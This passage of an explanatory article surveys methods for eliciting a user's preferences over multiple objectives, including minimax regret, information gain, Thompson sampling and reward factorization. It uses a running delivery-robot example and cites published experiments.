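None of the numbers rises from one column to the next. *Interactive Resolution of Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization Problems by Incremental Elicitation* (Benabbou and Perny, 2018) shows that this always holds, because each answer shrinks the set of weights over which the software takes the maximum. It also shows that enough questions will bring the regret down to any chosen level, including zero, because each answer permanently settles the comparison between two policies and the number of pairs is finite. The robot has six pairs, so it never needs more than six questions.

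Three questions is one more than necessary, since asking about B and C first and then about B and A would have been enough. The current-solution strategy targets the largest possible regret without accounting for how much regret could remain after each answer. A question about B and D could leave a minimax regret of 2, while one about B and C would leave at most 1.5 whichever way the user answered. The software would have to recompute the minimax regret for both answers to every possible question to find this out, which is trivial with four policies but soon takes a lot of computation with more.

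A user who doesn't mind a small loss can answer fewer questions by setting a tolerance. If the robot may stop once the minimax regret is below 1, two answers are enough. In this case the user would lose nothing by stopping then, or even before the first question, because B was the right policy all along and the three answers only proved it.

### What the robot still doesn't know

After the last question, w could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.71. That range is narrow enough to choose among these four policies, but the guarantee doesn't cover any others. If an engineer later adds a policy worth (9, 4), its utility is 4 + 5w, which is higher than B's when w is above 2/3. B's max regret is then no longer zero, so the robot has to ask again.

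Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights that would also suit later policies. They note that an accurate estimate of the weights carries over to a different set of policies, but a regret bound generally doesn't. They also note that minimax regret limits the loss after the questions have been asked, but doesn't show in advance how many questions it will take to reach a given limit.

Minimax regret can guarantee accurate weights if the software computes it over a much richer set of options. Suppose the true weights u and the estimated weights û are vectors scaled to length 1, and the options are all the non-negative vectors of length 1. The best option for the user is then u itself, with utility u·u = 1. An agent relying on its estimate would choose û, with utility u·û. The regret is

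1 − u·û = ½‖u − û‖²

where ‖u − û‖ is the distance between the two vectors. Reducing the minimax regret to ε²/2 therefore ensures that the estimate is within ε of the truth. The standard is demanding, since an error of at most 0.1 requires a regret of at most 0.005. For a robot with a fixed list of policies, it is hardly worth the user's time.

### Asking about rewards directly

Regan and Boutilier consider a harder problem in which the agent may not know the reward for any action in any state. They describe each policy by its occupancy frequencies, f, which give the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The policy's value is f·r, where r lists all the rewards. This is again a weighted sum, with the unknown rewards in place of the unknown weights, so the regret definitions apply unchanged.

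But a person would find lists of fractional frequencies as hard to compare as bags of rewards. Regan and Boutilier therefore use bound queries, in which the user says whether a single reward is at least some number b.

Decision analysts avoid asking people for numbers by using the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes. Suppose that an on-time delivery is worth 1 and a damaged one is worth 0. To find out whether a late delivery is worth at least 0.6, the software can ask whether the user would rather have a parcel that is certain to be late or one with a 60% chance of arriving on time and a 40% chance of arriving damaged. The expected utility of the gamble is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so a user who prefers the certain late delivery values it at 0.6 or more. The user does still have to think sensibly about probabilities.

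The current-solution strategy multiplies the width of each reward's possible range by how often the current policy or its most damaging rival would collect that reward. The software asks about the reward with the largest product and sets b to the middle of its range. If neither policy ever goes down a certain street, the software won't ask how bad it would be to get stuck there, however uncertain that is.

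The purpose of choosing questions by minimax regret is to learn the rewards only as precisely as a good policy requires. Bisection would take seven questions to find one reward to within 1% of its range, so 50 unknown rewards would take 350 questions, and many of the answers might not affect the policy.

An agent can ask even fewer questions if the reward has a known structure. Suppose five features describe each state, such as battery level and time of day, and each feature has four possible values. There are then 4⁵ = 1,024 states. If the reward is a sum of one part per feature, the agent has to learn only 5 × 4 = 20 numbers instead of one for each state. This assumes, for example, that the value of a full battery doesn't depend on the time of day. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) develops questions and planning algorithms for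 rewards of this kind and tests them on assistive technology and computer systems that manage their own resources.

The parts still need a common scale. *Minimax Regret Based Elicitation of Generalized Additive Utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) studies a more general model in which the parts can overlap. Its method relies mostly on local questions, which concern a few features at a time and can establish, for example, that a half-full battery is closer in value to a full one than to an empty one. Local questions can't establish whether the battery matters more than the time of day, so the method adds some global questions about complete outcomes to calibrate the parts against each other.

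### The cost of computing regret

With four policies, the robot needs 12 pairwise max regrets, one for each ordered pair. A Markov decision process can have far too many policies to compare this way. Regan and Boutilier treat the calculation as a game. The software chooses a policy f, and an imaginary adversary replies with the rewards r and the rival policy g that maximise the loss g·r − f·r. Finding the f that minimises this maximum loss is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

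Their method, constraint generation, avoids considering all the adversary's replies at once:

1. The software starts with a short list of replies, each consisting of a rival policy and a set of rewards.
2. It finds the policy whose largest loss against the listed replies is as small as possible. This is a linear program.
3. It searches for a reply that would cause this policy a larger loss than any on the list.
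4. If there is one, the software adds it to the list and goes back to step 2. If not, the policy has the smallest max regret.

In the robot's case, the list might begin with the reply "D, at w = 0". The software would choose D, which loses nothing against itself. The search would then turn up "A, at w = 1", against which D loses 9, and the software would have to find a compromise. (This version of the method also allows policies that choose actions at random, so the compromise could be a mixture.)

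The search in step 3 is the slow part because g and r are both unknown and the loss depends on their product. The search is easier if the software already has a list of every possibly optimal policy. The largest loss can always be reached with a rival from this list, so the software can solve one small linear program per listed policy and take the largest result. But the list is often too long for this to help.

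Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, found that using only a small subset of the possibly optimal policies could make computing minimax regret much faster while still approximating it very closely. Their 2011 work on online optimisation adds a way to build the subset with a known limit on the error.

Suppose the list contains only the robot's policies A and D. Their utilities cross at w = 0.5, where both are worth 5.5. The best policies at that weight, B and C, are worth 7, so using only the list could give an error of 1.5. After the software adds B, the utilities of D and B cross at w = 4/11, and those of B and A cross at w = 5/7. C is better than both B and D by 0.82 at 4/11, but no policy is better than those on the list at 5/7. The software then adds C, and the error falls to zero. The error is always largest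 at a crossing point or an end of the feasible interval, so the software doesn't have to check the weights in between. With more unknowns, it checks the corners of regions instead.

On randomly generated problems, the error fell below 1% of its starting value with 500 policies on the list and to nearly 0.1% with 2,000. If the list's error is at most ε, the max regret of the policy chosen using it is at most 2ε above the true minimax regret. The software can build the list before the interview, then replace policies with new ones as the user's answers rule them out. This makes the approximation more precise during the interview without lengthening the wait between questions.

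### Asking while searching for a route

Benabbou and Perny compared three procedures for finding a route. One searched first and asked questions afterwards, while the other two asked questions during the search. All three used current-solution queries and stopped at a minimax regret of 0.01.

In the first of these, the software estimated the total costs of all the unfinished routes before extending any of them, and asked questions until one had a small enough max regret. It then extended that route. In the second, the software asked questions only when a newly finished route pushed the minimax regret of the finished routes above the limit. The averages below are for 30 simulated users on networks of 200 places.

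| Kinds of cost | Search first | Ask about estimated routes | Ask about finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 min, 3.7 questions | 0.5 min, 6.3 questions | 2.9 min, 3.5 questions |
| 3 | 1.3 min, 8.3 questions | 1.1 min, 12.5 questions | 25.1 min, 6.8 questions |
| 4 | 131.5 min, 12.5 questions | 1.5 min, 17.9 questions | 78.2 min, 10.2 questions |
| 5 | 192.7 min, 23.5 questions | 2.2 min, 28.1 questions | 603.2 min, 13.1 questions |

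Asking about finished routes always needed the fewest questions, and with four kinds of cost it was also faster than searching first. With five kinds of cost, asking about estimated routes needed about five more questions than searching first, which most users would probably accept to avoid a three-hour wait.

The estimates lead to extra questions because they are optimistic. For each kind of cost separately, the software assumes the lowest possible amount needed to finish the route, even if no single route achieves all these minimums together, so some questions are about routes that don't exist. This mattered less on larger networks. With 500 places and three kinds of cost, asking about estimated routes took 5.8 minutes and 10.6 questions, while searching first took 28.8 minutes and 11.5 questions. Another advantage of finished routes is that the software can show them to a person on a map,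 though the simulated users couldn't benefit from this.

In a small example from Benabbou and Perny's 2018 paper, one answer shortens the search. The network has six possible routes and two kinds of cost, and the user's hidden weight on the first cost is 0.6. The software has finished two routes, with costs of (5, 4) and (1, 8), and asks the user to compare them. The user prefers the second route, whose weighted cost is 3.8 rather than 4.6, so the weight on the first cost must be at least 0.5. The unfinished routes would cost at least (4, 7) and (9, 2), which are both worse than (1, 8) for every weight in that range, so the software can stop without asking another question.

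### Decision trees and gambles

In their 2017 work on decision trees, Benabbou and Perny use standard gambles instead of current-solution queries. A policy in a decision tree leads to many possible outcomes with different probabilities, and they considered two such policies too hard for a person to compare.

The software works backwards from the last decisions. At each one, it computes the minimax regret of the available options. If this is too high, it picks the outcome those options could lead to whose utility has the widest range of possible values. It then offers the user a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble whose expected utility is the middle of the range, so either answer halves the range. Once the regret is low enough, the software keeps one option and moves back to the previous decision. In one tree with eight policies, the software needed to ask only one question,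 a choice between an outcome of 5 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 20.

Small losses at successive decisions can add up. If the total regret must not exceed δ and no path through the tree has more than η decisions, the software allows a regret of at most δ/η at each decision. This also limits the number of questions to log₂(2η/δ) per outcome, rounded up, whereas current-solution queries have no comparably useful limit. With six decisions in a row and δ = 0.1, the limit is seven questions per outcome.

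Such a tree can have 4,096 outcomes, so the limit allows more than 28,000 questions, but the simulated users answered about 20. Most of this reduction comes from assuming that utility is a smooth, rising function of the outcome. The software builds this function from a few standard curves, so an answer about one outcome restricts the utilities of all the others. The choice of questions also reduces the number needed. In a test with 100 options, the method found the best one after about 15 questions, while more than 30% of the initial regret remained after the same number of randomly chosen gambles.

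Halving the tolerance to 0.05 raised the number of questions on these trees only from 19.7 to 22.3, and the computing time stayed at about a second. Computing all the possibly optimal policies before asking anything reduced the number of questions to 12.2 but took 35 minutes. Here, asking about ten more questions avoids over half an hour of computing, although the computer could do that work before the user is available.

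### Where current-solution queries fall behind

The current-solution rule is a popular way to choose queries, but it doesn't always lead to the fewest questions. In *An Interactive Polyhedral Approach for Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Incomplete Preference Information*, Benabbou and Lust (2019) tested it against two simpler strategies. Their software finds the corners of the set of feasible weights, computes the best solution at each corner, and asks the user to compare two of these solutions. It can choose the pair by the current-solution rule, at random, or by taking the two solutions whose objective values are furthest apart.

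For the robot, the corners are the ends of the interval. D is the best policy at w = 0 and A is the best at w = 1, so the software asks the user to compare them. The user prefers A, so w is at least 0.5. B and C tie for best at 0.5, and A is still best at 1. If the software picks B for the lower end, it asks the user to compare B and A. The user prefers B, which narrows the interval to between 0.5 and 5/7. B is now best at both ends. Because the utilities are straight lines, B is also best everywhere in between, so two questions are enough.

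Benabbou and Lust tested the strategies on the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect every point in a network with the lowest total weight. They simulated the users and averaged the results over 30 runs. With two objectives the strategies are identical, since there are only two corners to compare. With six objectives and 100 points, the current-solution rule took 75.7 questions to bring the regret to zero, compared with 51.5 for random pairs and 49.1 for the most distant pairs. The ranking was the same for finding the best tour of 100 cities, with 68.8, 45.0 and 41.7 questions respectively.

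They explain the result by noting that the current solution often stays the same after an answer, so the software keeps asking about it. The robot's three questions all involved B, for example. The other strategies include solutions about which the software has less information. However, the strategies performed almost equally well during the first 20 questions, and by then the regret was already close to zero. The current-solution rule fell behind only later, as the last of the regret was removed, and a person is unlikely to answer that many questions. Also, the random pairs contained only solutions that were already the best for some feasible weights.

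The software also needs more questions after finding the best solution to prove that it is best. When it asked about the most distant pairs, it found the best network after 38.7 questions on average, but needed another ten to prove it. Allowing a regret of up to 10% of the largest possible error brought the total down to at most 20 questions in every network problem tested. For real users, tolerating a reasonable amount of regret may save more effort than a better rule for choosing questions.

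The network experiments also complicate the case for asking during planning. Benabbou and Perny's method built a network one link at a time, asking the user about individual links when necessary. In Benabbou and Lust's comparison, with six objectives and 100 points, it took 146.2 questions, about three times as many as asking about complete networks at the corners, and was about three times slower. The link-by-link method had smaller errors, though, when the user answered only a few questions. The number of corners can also grow exponentially with the number of objectives. With six, the corner method had to solve about 1,260 planning problems per user. Each was easy in this case, but a reinforcement learning agent might need hours of training for every one.

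*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) describes regret-based narrowing as the dominant approach to such problems, but argues that it is too slow for live interaction and that inconsistent answers can leave no feasible weights. It instead proposes fitting the weights to the answers by maximum likelihood, so an answer can count as evidence without ruling out any weights.

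## Choosing questions when beliefs are probabilities

With a feasible set, one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights. Bayesian methods avoid this by giving every possible weight a probability. Each answer changes these probabilities, and later answers can undo the effect of a mistake.

To do this, the software needs a response model, an assumption about how a user's weights and answers are linked. The usual choice is the logistic model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. Under it, a user with weights w prefers x to y with probability

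P(x over y | w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β w·(x − y)))

The number β sets how reliable the user is. When β is 1, the user picks an option worth one point more than its rival 73% of the time, and an option worth three points more 95% of the time. A very large β gives the error-free user of the earlier methods, and a β of zero gives a user who tosses a coin. (Whether real people answer like this is another matter.)

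After each answer, the software applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each weight by the probability that a user with that weight would give this answer, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose the delivery robot assigns probability 0.25 to each of four values of w, the user's weight on speed: 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85. The best policies at these weights are D, C, B and A respectively. The robot asks "A or D?" If β is 1, users with these weights would pick A with probabilities of about 0.001, 0.06, 0.86 and 0.998. If the user picks A, the probabilities of the four weights become 0.0004, 0.03, 0.45 and 0.52.

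A user with w = 0.6 has a 14% chance of picking D instead. That choice would cut the probability of the true weight to 7%. If the user then picked B over C, it would rise again to 20%.

A robot that has to start work before it is certain can use the policy with the highest expected utility. When utility is a weighted sum, this is the policy that is best at the average weight. After the answer "A over D", the average weight is 0.72, so the robot would choose A, but only by a small margin, because B is best up to 0.71.

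The starting probabilities don't have to be equal. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gets them from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Weights that would make the demonstrated behaviour valuable start with a higher probability. Demonstrations give a rough idea of everything the person wants, and comparisons then fill in the details. The paper proves that a robot should collect demonstrations before asking its questions.

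### Volume removal

With four possible weights, the software can update the probability of each one separately. When there are several objectives, the distribution soon becomes too complicated to write down, so the software works with a sample of weights drawn from it.

It still has to choose a question, and a popular way to do so is volume removal. If the software multiplies the probabilities of the weights by the probability of an answer and leaves out the rescaling, they add up to less than one. The missing amount is the volume that the answer removes. If P(q) is the overall probability of answer q, averaged over the weights, then answer q removes 1 − P(q). The expected volume removed is therefore

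1 − Σ P(q)²

where the sum runs over the possible answers. With two options this is largest, at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. The idea is to halve the possibilities, much as bisection does.

However, showing the user the same option twice makes both answers equally likely. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that such a question always gets the highest possible score, even though the answer contains no information. For the robot, "A or D?" scores 0.4992 and "B or C?" scores 0.4990, while "B or B?" scores 0.5. The paper concludes that volume removal has worked in practice only because the best question is hard to find, so the software gets stuck on another question that scores nearly as well and happens to be useful.

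Questions about nearly identical options are almost as bad. In an example from the 2020 paper, a self-driving car has to find its passenger's preferred merging speed within a range of 20 to 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 would split this range in half, but nobody could answer that question.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain, which takes account of how hard a question is for the user. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the two possible answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

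H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The information gain of a question is then

H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

A question's expected information gain is the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the user's weights. The remaining uncertainty is the user's own indecision. A good question is therefore one whose answer the agent can't predict but the user finds obvious.

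The result is exactly the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. Four equally likely weights amount to 2 bits of uncertainty, and asking "A or D?" reduces this to 1.24 bits on average, a gain of 0.76. The table gives the figures for all six pairs of policies and for the useless question. (The gains are calculated before rounding.)

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | User's own uncertainty | Information gain | Expected volume removed |
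|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or D? | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.499 |
| A or C? | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.460 |
| B or D? | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.476 |
| B or C? | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.499 |
| A or B? | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.403 |
| C or D? | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.399 |
| B or B? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |

"A or D?" and "B or C?" both separate the two lower weights from the two higher ones. If the user never made mistakes, the answer to either question would give exactly one bit of information. But at w = 0.6, B is worth only 0.6 points more than C, so the user would pick C 35% of the time. A is worth 1.8 points more than D, so the user would pick D only 14% of the time. Because the user answers "A or D?" more reliably, it is more than twice as informative as "B or C?", yet volume removal scores the two questions almost equally.

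Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks, including driving and throwing objects into baskets, with 100 simulated users. Choosing questions by information gain sped up learning of the weights in all four tasks, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions.

They also ran a study with real people, 15 for two of the simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each method. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. With volume removal, they sometimes couldn't tell the two options apart. For the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from the information-gain questions. This is better evidence than most in this field, though the researchers had first asked everyone to rank the task's features to encourage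 consistent answers, and an ordinary user would not have had that preparation.

### Knowing when to stop

Choosing the most informative question each time, without planning ahead, is a greedy strategy. It isn't always optimal, but Bıyık and colleagues show that, with a finite list of possible questions, it gathers at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence if it can ask roughly three times as many questions.

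They also score each question by its information gain minus a penalty for burdens such as the user's time. The agent should stop asking when even the best question has a negative score. This works because the information in different answers can overlap, so on average a question can't become more valuable after the user has answered others. If no question is worth asking now, no series of questions is either.

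The penalty for asking a question has to be in bits, but it is hard to say how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. In the experiments, the penalty was set by running 100 simulated users and checking when the learning levelled off.

### Different weights can give the same behaviour

Information gain includes everything the agent learns about the weights, even what doesn't affect its behavior. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, argue that maximizing it wastes questions. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated self-driving car and compared each with the weights of a hypothetical user. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values. Evidently, many different sets of weights made the car drive in almost the same way.

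Wilde and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways to measure how well an agent has learned:

- Weight error = ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the estimated weights and the true ones.
- Path error = (cost of the learned path ÷ cost of the user's best path) − 1, with both costs calculated from the user's true weights.

The robot maximizes utility instead of minimizing cost, so its equivalent of path error is the share of utility lost. If the user's true weight is 0.6, any estimate from 0.5 to 0.71 leads to policy B and loses nothing. An estimate of 0.75 leads to policy A, which loses 11%.

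Their method chooses questions by regret, as minimax regret does, but it also takes account of how likely each loss is. For two possible sets of weights u and v, the score is

P(u) × P(v) × [r(u, v) + r(v, u)]

where r(u, v) measures how badly the best path for u would serve a user whose weights are v. They call the sum in brackets the symmetric regret. The software finds the two sets of weights with the highest score, which is the probabilistic maximum regret, and asks the user to compare their best paths. Finding the true maximum is a hard optimisation problem, so the software samples some weights, computes their best paths in advance and searches through the pairs.

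Wilde and colleagues tested this against information gain on three tasks with simulated users, who answered ten questions each.

| Task | Path error with information gain | Path error with maximum regret | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 weights | Slightly lower after the last two questions | Lower between questions 2 and 8 | 84% against 94% |
| Driving with extra features | Median of about 0.05 at the end, little progress after question 6 | Mean and median near zero by question 8 | 92% against 96% |
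| Mobile robot, 19 weights | Median of zero by question 8, but a mean of about 0.15 | Near zero in almost all runs after question 5 | 99% for both |

The last column gives the figure for information gain first. Regret led to easier questions in both driving tasks without any term for the user's indecision, because two paths with a large regret between them differ a lot in value to the user.

Information gain had lower weight error than regret in the simple driving task, and the two methods did equally poorly on this measure in the mobile robot task. Weight error alone therefore gave no reason to prefer regret.

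The method also still worked when its response model was slightly wrong. The model had users answering correctly 85% of the time however similar the options were, while the simulated users followed the logistic model. But the experiments involved no real people. The researchers drew the simulated users' weights at random, so some of these users had strange tastes, such as wanting the car not to follow the road.

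Wilde and colleagues also tested the car in five new traffic situations. An estimate's path error in the original situation predicted its path error in the new ones well, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation for weight error was only 0.28, even though weights carry over to new situations and paths don't. Perfectly accurate weights would have worked in every situation, but ten questions rarely produce them. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted path error in new situations. Its weights describe how the user feels about particular areas of a building, so questions about one route reveal little about areas the route never enters.

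### When the two criteria disagree

For the delivery robot, "A or D?" is the best first question under both criteria because it has the highest information gain and the highest symmetric regret. Giving A to a user with w = 0.1 would lose 79% of the available utility, and giving D to a user with w = 0.85 would lose 73%.

After the user picks A, the criteria select different questions. The likely weights are now 0.6, with probability 0.45, and 0.85, with probability 0.52. B is the best policy for the first and A for the second, so the regret criterion selects "A or B?". Each policy loses 11% of the utility if the other is best, which gives a score of 0.45 × 0.52 × 0.22, or about 0.05. "A or C?" scores only 0.01, because C is very unlikely to be the best policy.

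Information gain selects "A or C?", which provides 0.29 bits compared with 0.14 for "A or B?". The user would pick A over C 95% of the time at w = 0.85 but close to 50% of the time at w = 0.6, so the answer provides quite a lot of information about which weight is right. A and B are within a point of each other at both weights, so the user's choice between them is less reliable.

Information gain does better here, even if we judge only the robot's behaviour. If the robot stopped asking now and used A, its expected utility would be 7.49. Asking "A or B?" before choosing the best policy would raise this to 7.68, while asking "A or C?" would raise it to 7.75. A robot could choose its questions directly by this expected utility, but it would have to work out the best policy for both answers to every possible question.

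Regret works better than information gain when the robot's remaining uncertainty about w doesn't affect which policy is best. Suppose the robot has narrowed w down to 0.75 or 1, with equal probabilities. Policy A is best at both weights, so no answer can change what the robot should do, and every pair has a symmetric regret of zero. But "A or B?" still has an information gain of about 0.10 bits, so a robot using information gain would keep asking unless the penalty for each question was set high enough.

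This second case probably becomes more common as the number of weights grows. In the mobile robot task, 19 unknown weights produced only 5 to 32 different sampled paths, depending on the start and destination, so most information about the weights could not have affected the route.

### Learning about the user and the task together

So far, the robot has known how fast and how careful each policy is, but it may have to find out by trying them. A multi-armed bandit is the simplest model of this problem. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and each choice gives a random reward. With several objectives, the reward is a vector, and the agent knows neither the average vector for each arm nor the user's weights.

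Hayes and colleagues describe interactive Thompson sampling, a method from 2017 that learns both. It builds on Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on a random draw from its beliefs. In each round, the agent:

1. draws a plausible value vector for every arm from its beliefs about the task
2. draws plausible weights from its beliefs about the user
3. uses the arm that is best if both draws are right
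4. updates its beliefs about that arm with the reward it receives.

When the agent knows little, the draws vary widely and it tries many arms. As it learns, the draws become more alike and it settles on the arms that seem best. Lecture slides from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* point out that this balances trying new things against using what works, with no setting to tune.

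The software uses the user's answers to update its beliefs about the weights through Bayesian logistic regression, which combines the logistic model with starting probabilities for the weights. Without those starting probabilities, a few consistent answers can lead the software to put nearly infinite weight on one objective, after which no further question seems useful.

The agent also uses its uncertainty to decide which questions to ask. One way is to make every draw twice and ask the user only if the two draws give different best arms. Suppose the delivery robot already knows the values of its four policies. With four equally likely weights, two draws would give different best policies 75% of the time. After the user picks A over D, this would fall to 53%, and the two policies would usually be A and B. If w could only be 0.75 or 1, both draws would always give A and the robot would never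 ask. This method avoids the waste that Wilde and colleagues object to, because two weights with the same best policy never lead to a question.

In simulations, interactive Thompson sampling lost only slightly more utility while learning than ordinary Thompson sampling that was given the user's weights from the start. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues later used a Gaussian process to extend the approach to non-linear preferences, and found that the number of questions grew much more slowly than the number of rounds.

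The timing of questions can matter too. An early question may be about arms that the agent has barely tried, while a late one leaves less time to use the answer. In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024), the agent has one budget for trying arms and another for asking questions. It decides when to ask by simulating possible futures, and was significantly more likely to find the best policy than an agent that asked at fixed intervals.

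A bandit has no states, so these methods don't directly cover tasks in which one action affects what the agent can do next. Ellen Novoseller's 2020 dissertation, *Online Learning from Human Feedback*, develops a related method, Dueling Posterior Sampling, for full reinforcement learning problems. The agent draws two complete guesses about how the world works and what the user wants, acts on each, and asks the user which run was better. The method performed competitively in simulations.

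### Weights over a language model's rewards

People also disagree about what makes a good chatbot reply, but there is no agreed list of objectives for one. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn the list from a dataset in which many people have compared pairs of replies. Their software looks for a small number of base reward functions that can explain each person's choices when added together with weights specific to that person. A base function is a pattern in how people's judgements vary, and it need not match a named quality such as politeness.

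For a new user, the base functions are fixed and only the weights are unknown, as with the delivery robot. The software estimates the weights with the logistic model and tracks which other weights are still plausible. It then asks about the pair of replies for which its prediction could be furthest off. In practice, these replies differ in the combination of base functions that earlier questions have tested least. The software can have the language model write two replies with roughly the right difference, so it doesn't have to find such a pair in a list.

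Between 10 and 20 questions were enough to estimate a user's weights. With simulated users, five answers gave better predictions than a standard reward model shared by everyone. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on real people, who preferred the personalised replies to the default ones from OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time. This is good evidence that a few comparisons can make replies suit someone better. The test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the questions carefully, because the default replies involved no questions.

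### Neural network rewards

Estimating information gain requires samples from the agent's beliefs. Sampling is easy when the reward function has a handful of weights, but it takes a lot of computation when the function is a neural network with thousands of parameters or more. A common substitute is to train several networks separately and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the problem to a manageable size. They first train the network briefly on a small set of answers and record how its parameters change. They use these changes to choose 200 directions, and from then on adjust the network only along those. The agent's beliefs are then a probability distribution over 200 numbers, one for each direction. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool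 for tracking an uncertain quantity from noisy measurements, updates this distribution without reprocessing earlier answers.

On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, this method predicted the simulated user's preferences as well as or better than four alternatives, and it was about five times as fast as training several networks. But policies trained on the learned rewards were of similar quality for all the methods. More accurate predictions of a user's answers evidently don't always improve the agent's behaviour, which fits the argument of Wilde and colleagues.

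The filter assumes a single cluster of plausible rewards, so Zhou and Biyik recommend the method for learning from one person. When they tried it on answers from many people with different preferences, neither their method nor the alternatives made good predictions.

### Users with more than one set of priorities

Even one person's weights may change over the day. Suppose the robot's user is in a hurry in the mornings, with a weight of 0.85 on speed, and relaxed in the afternoons, with a weight of 0.35. Software that assumes one weight might estimate the average, 0.6, and choose B. B is a sensible compromise if the robot has to use the same policy all day, but the user would be better off with A in the mornings and C in the afternoons.

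*Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) models preferences as a mixture of several types, each with its own weights. The software learns each type's weights and how common that type is. The types can describe one person in different circumstances or several people with different priorities.

A question can now help identify which type is behind an answer or refine a particular type's weights, and each aim has its own version of information gain. For the robot, "A or D?" would be good for telling the morning user from the afternoon one, while "A or B?" might help refine the morning weight. In the experiments, questions about the type produced quick progress that soon levelled off, while questions about the weights worked more slowly and less reliably. Combining the two scores gave the best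 results.

The researchers tested the approach with simulated users on two standard optimisation problems and on the design of a chemical plant with seven objectives. In one comparison, the mixture model had a regret of 0.28, compared with 0.70 for a method that assumed a single utility. The advantage depends on there being several types. When the simulated user had only one, a method designed for a single utility did best, though the mixture model was close. The mixture model also slightly underestimated how common the rarest type was, because few answers came from it.

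### Does it pay to choose the questions?

The agent could skip this calculation and ask random questions. For the delivery robot, a random pair of different policies has an average information gain of 0.45 bits, against 0.76 for the best pair. Choosing carefully therefore makes the first answer about 1.7 times as informative, which is a useful but modest improvement.

Choosing questions by a poor criterion can be worse than choosing them at random. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, users made more mistakes on questions chosen by volume removal than on random ones. Zhou and Biyik compared information gain with two other criteria, the disagreement between sampled rewards and the entropy of the predicted answer, which does not account for the user's own indecision. They tested all three with five ways of representing uncertainty, and only information gain did at least as well as random questions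 in all five.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, report only a modest benefit from active selection. Their agent learns a separate reward function for each of several people with conflicting priorities, then trains a set of policies that trade off these rewards. By default, it asks each person about random pairs of short clips of its behaviour. In one test with simulated people, it instead considered ten times as many pairs and selected the most uncertain. The resulting policies were consistently but only slightly better.

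Clip length mattered more. With 300 questions per person, single-step clips led to faster progress at first, but 50-step clips gave better policies in the end. Adikari and colleagues suggest that longer clips provide more context for learning the reward. They kept the random questions, which need no uncertainty estimates.

The benefit could be larger in other settings. The test used the entropy of the predicted answer instead of information gain, and the agent had to learn entire reward functions from hundreds of answers. When only a few weights are unknown and the user will answer at most ten questions, each question matters more, and the calculation takes little time.

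The set of possible questions can also matter as much as the rule for choosing among them. In Wilde and colleagues' mobile robot task, choosing questions by information gain worked very poorly when the options were pairs of random paths. For a fair comparison, the researchers had to use paths that were each the best for some set of weights.

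## Modelling the utility with a Gaussian process

Every method so far assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers add policy E, which scores (6.4, 7.4), and a new user judges each policy by the worse of its two scores, treating one parcel as comparable to one point of care. To this user, E is worth 6.4, B is worth 6, C is worth 5, and A and D are worth 1 each, so E is the best policy.

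No choice of weights makes E the best option. Its weighted utility is 7.4 − w, which is higher than B's only when w is below 0.47 and higher than C's only when w is above 0.53. At w = 0.5, where E comes closest, it is still 0.1 below both.

The earlier methods would also give no warning that anything was wrong. This user prefers B to C and B to A, just like the user with w = 0.6. Software that narrows the weights would put w between 0.5 and 5/7, find that B has a max regret of zero, and stop. If it went on to ask about B and E, the user would pick E, which requires w to be below 0.47, and no feasible weights would remain. Bayesian software could carry on, but only by treating one of the user's accurate answers as a mistake.

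A weighted sum is the right model for some users. Hayes and colleagues give the example of objectives that are goods with market prices, where the prices are the weights. But they think a wind farm operator, who has to trade power against turbine wear, would probably have non-linear preferences.

### Averages and single runs

Alternating between B and C, as suggested earlier, averages (6.5, 7.5), which beats E on both objectives. Running B on two days out of three and C on the third is even better for this user, because it averages (7, 7). Mixing B and C may therefore make E unnecessary for any user.

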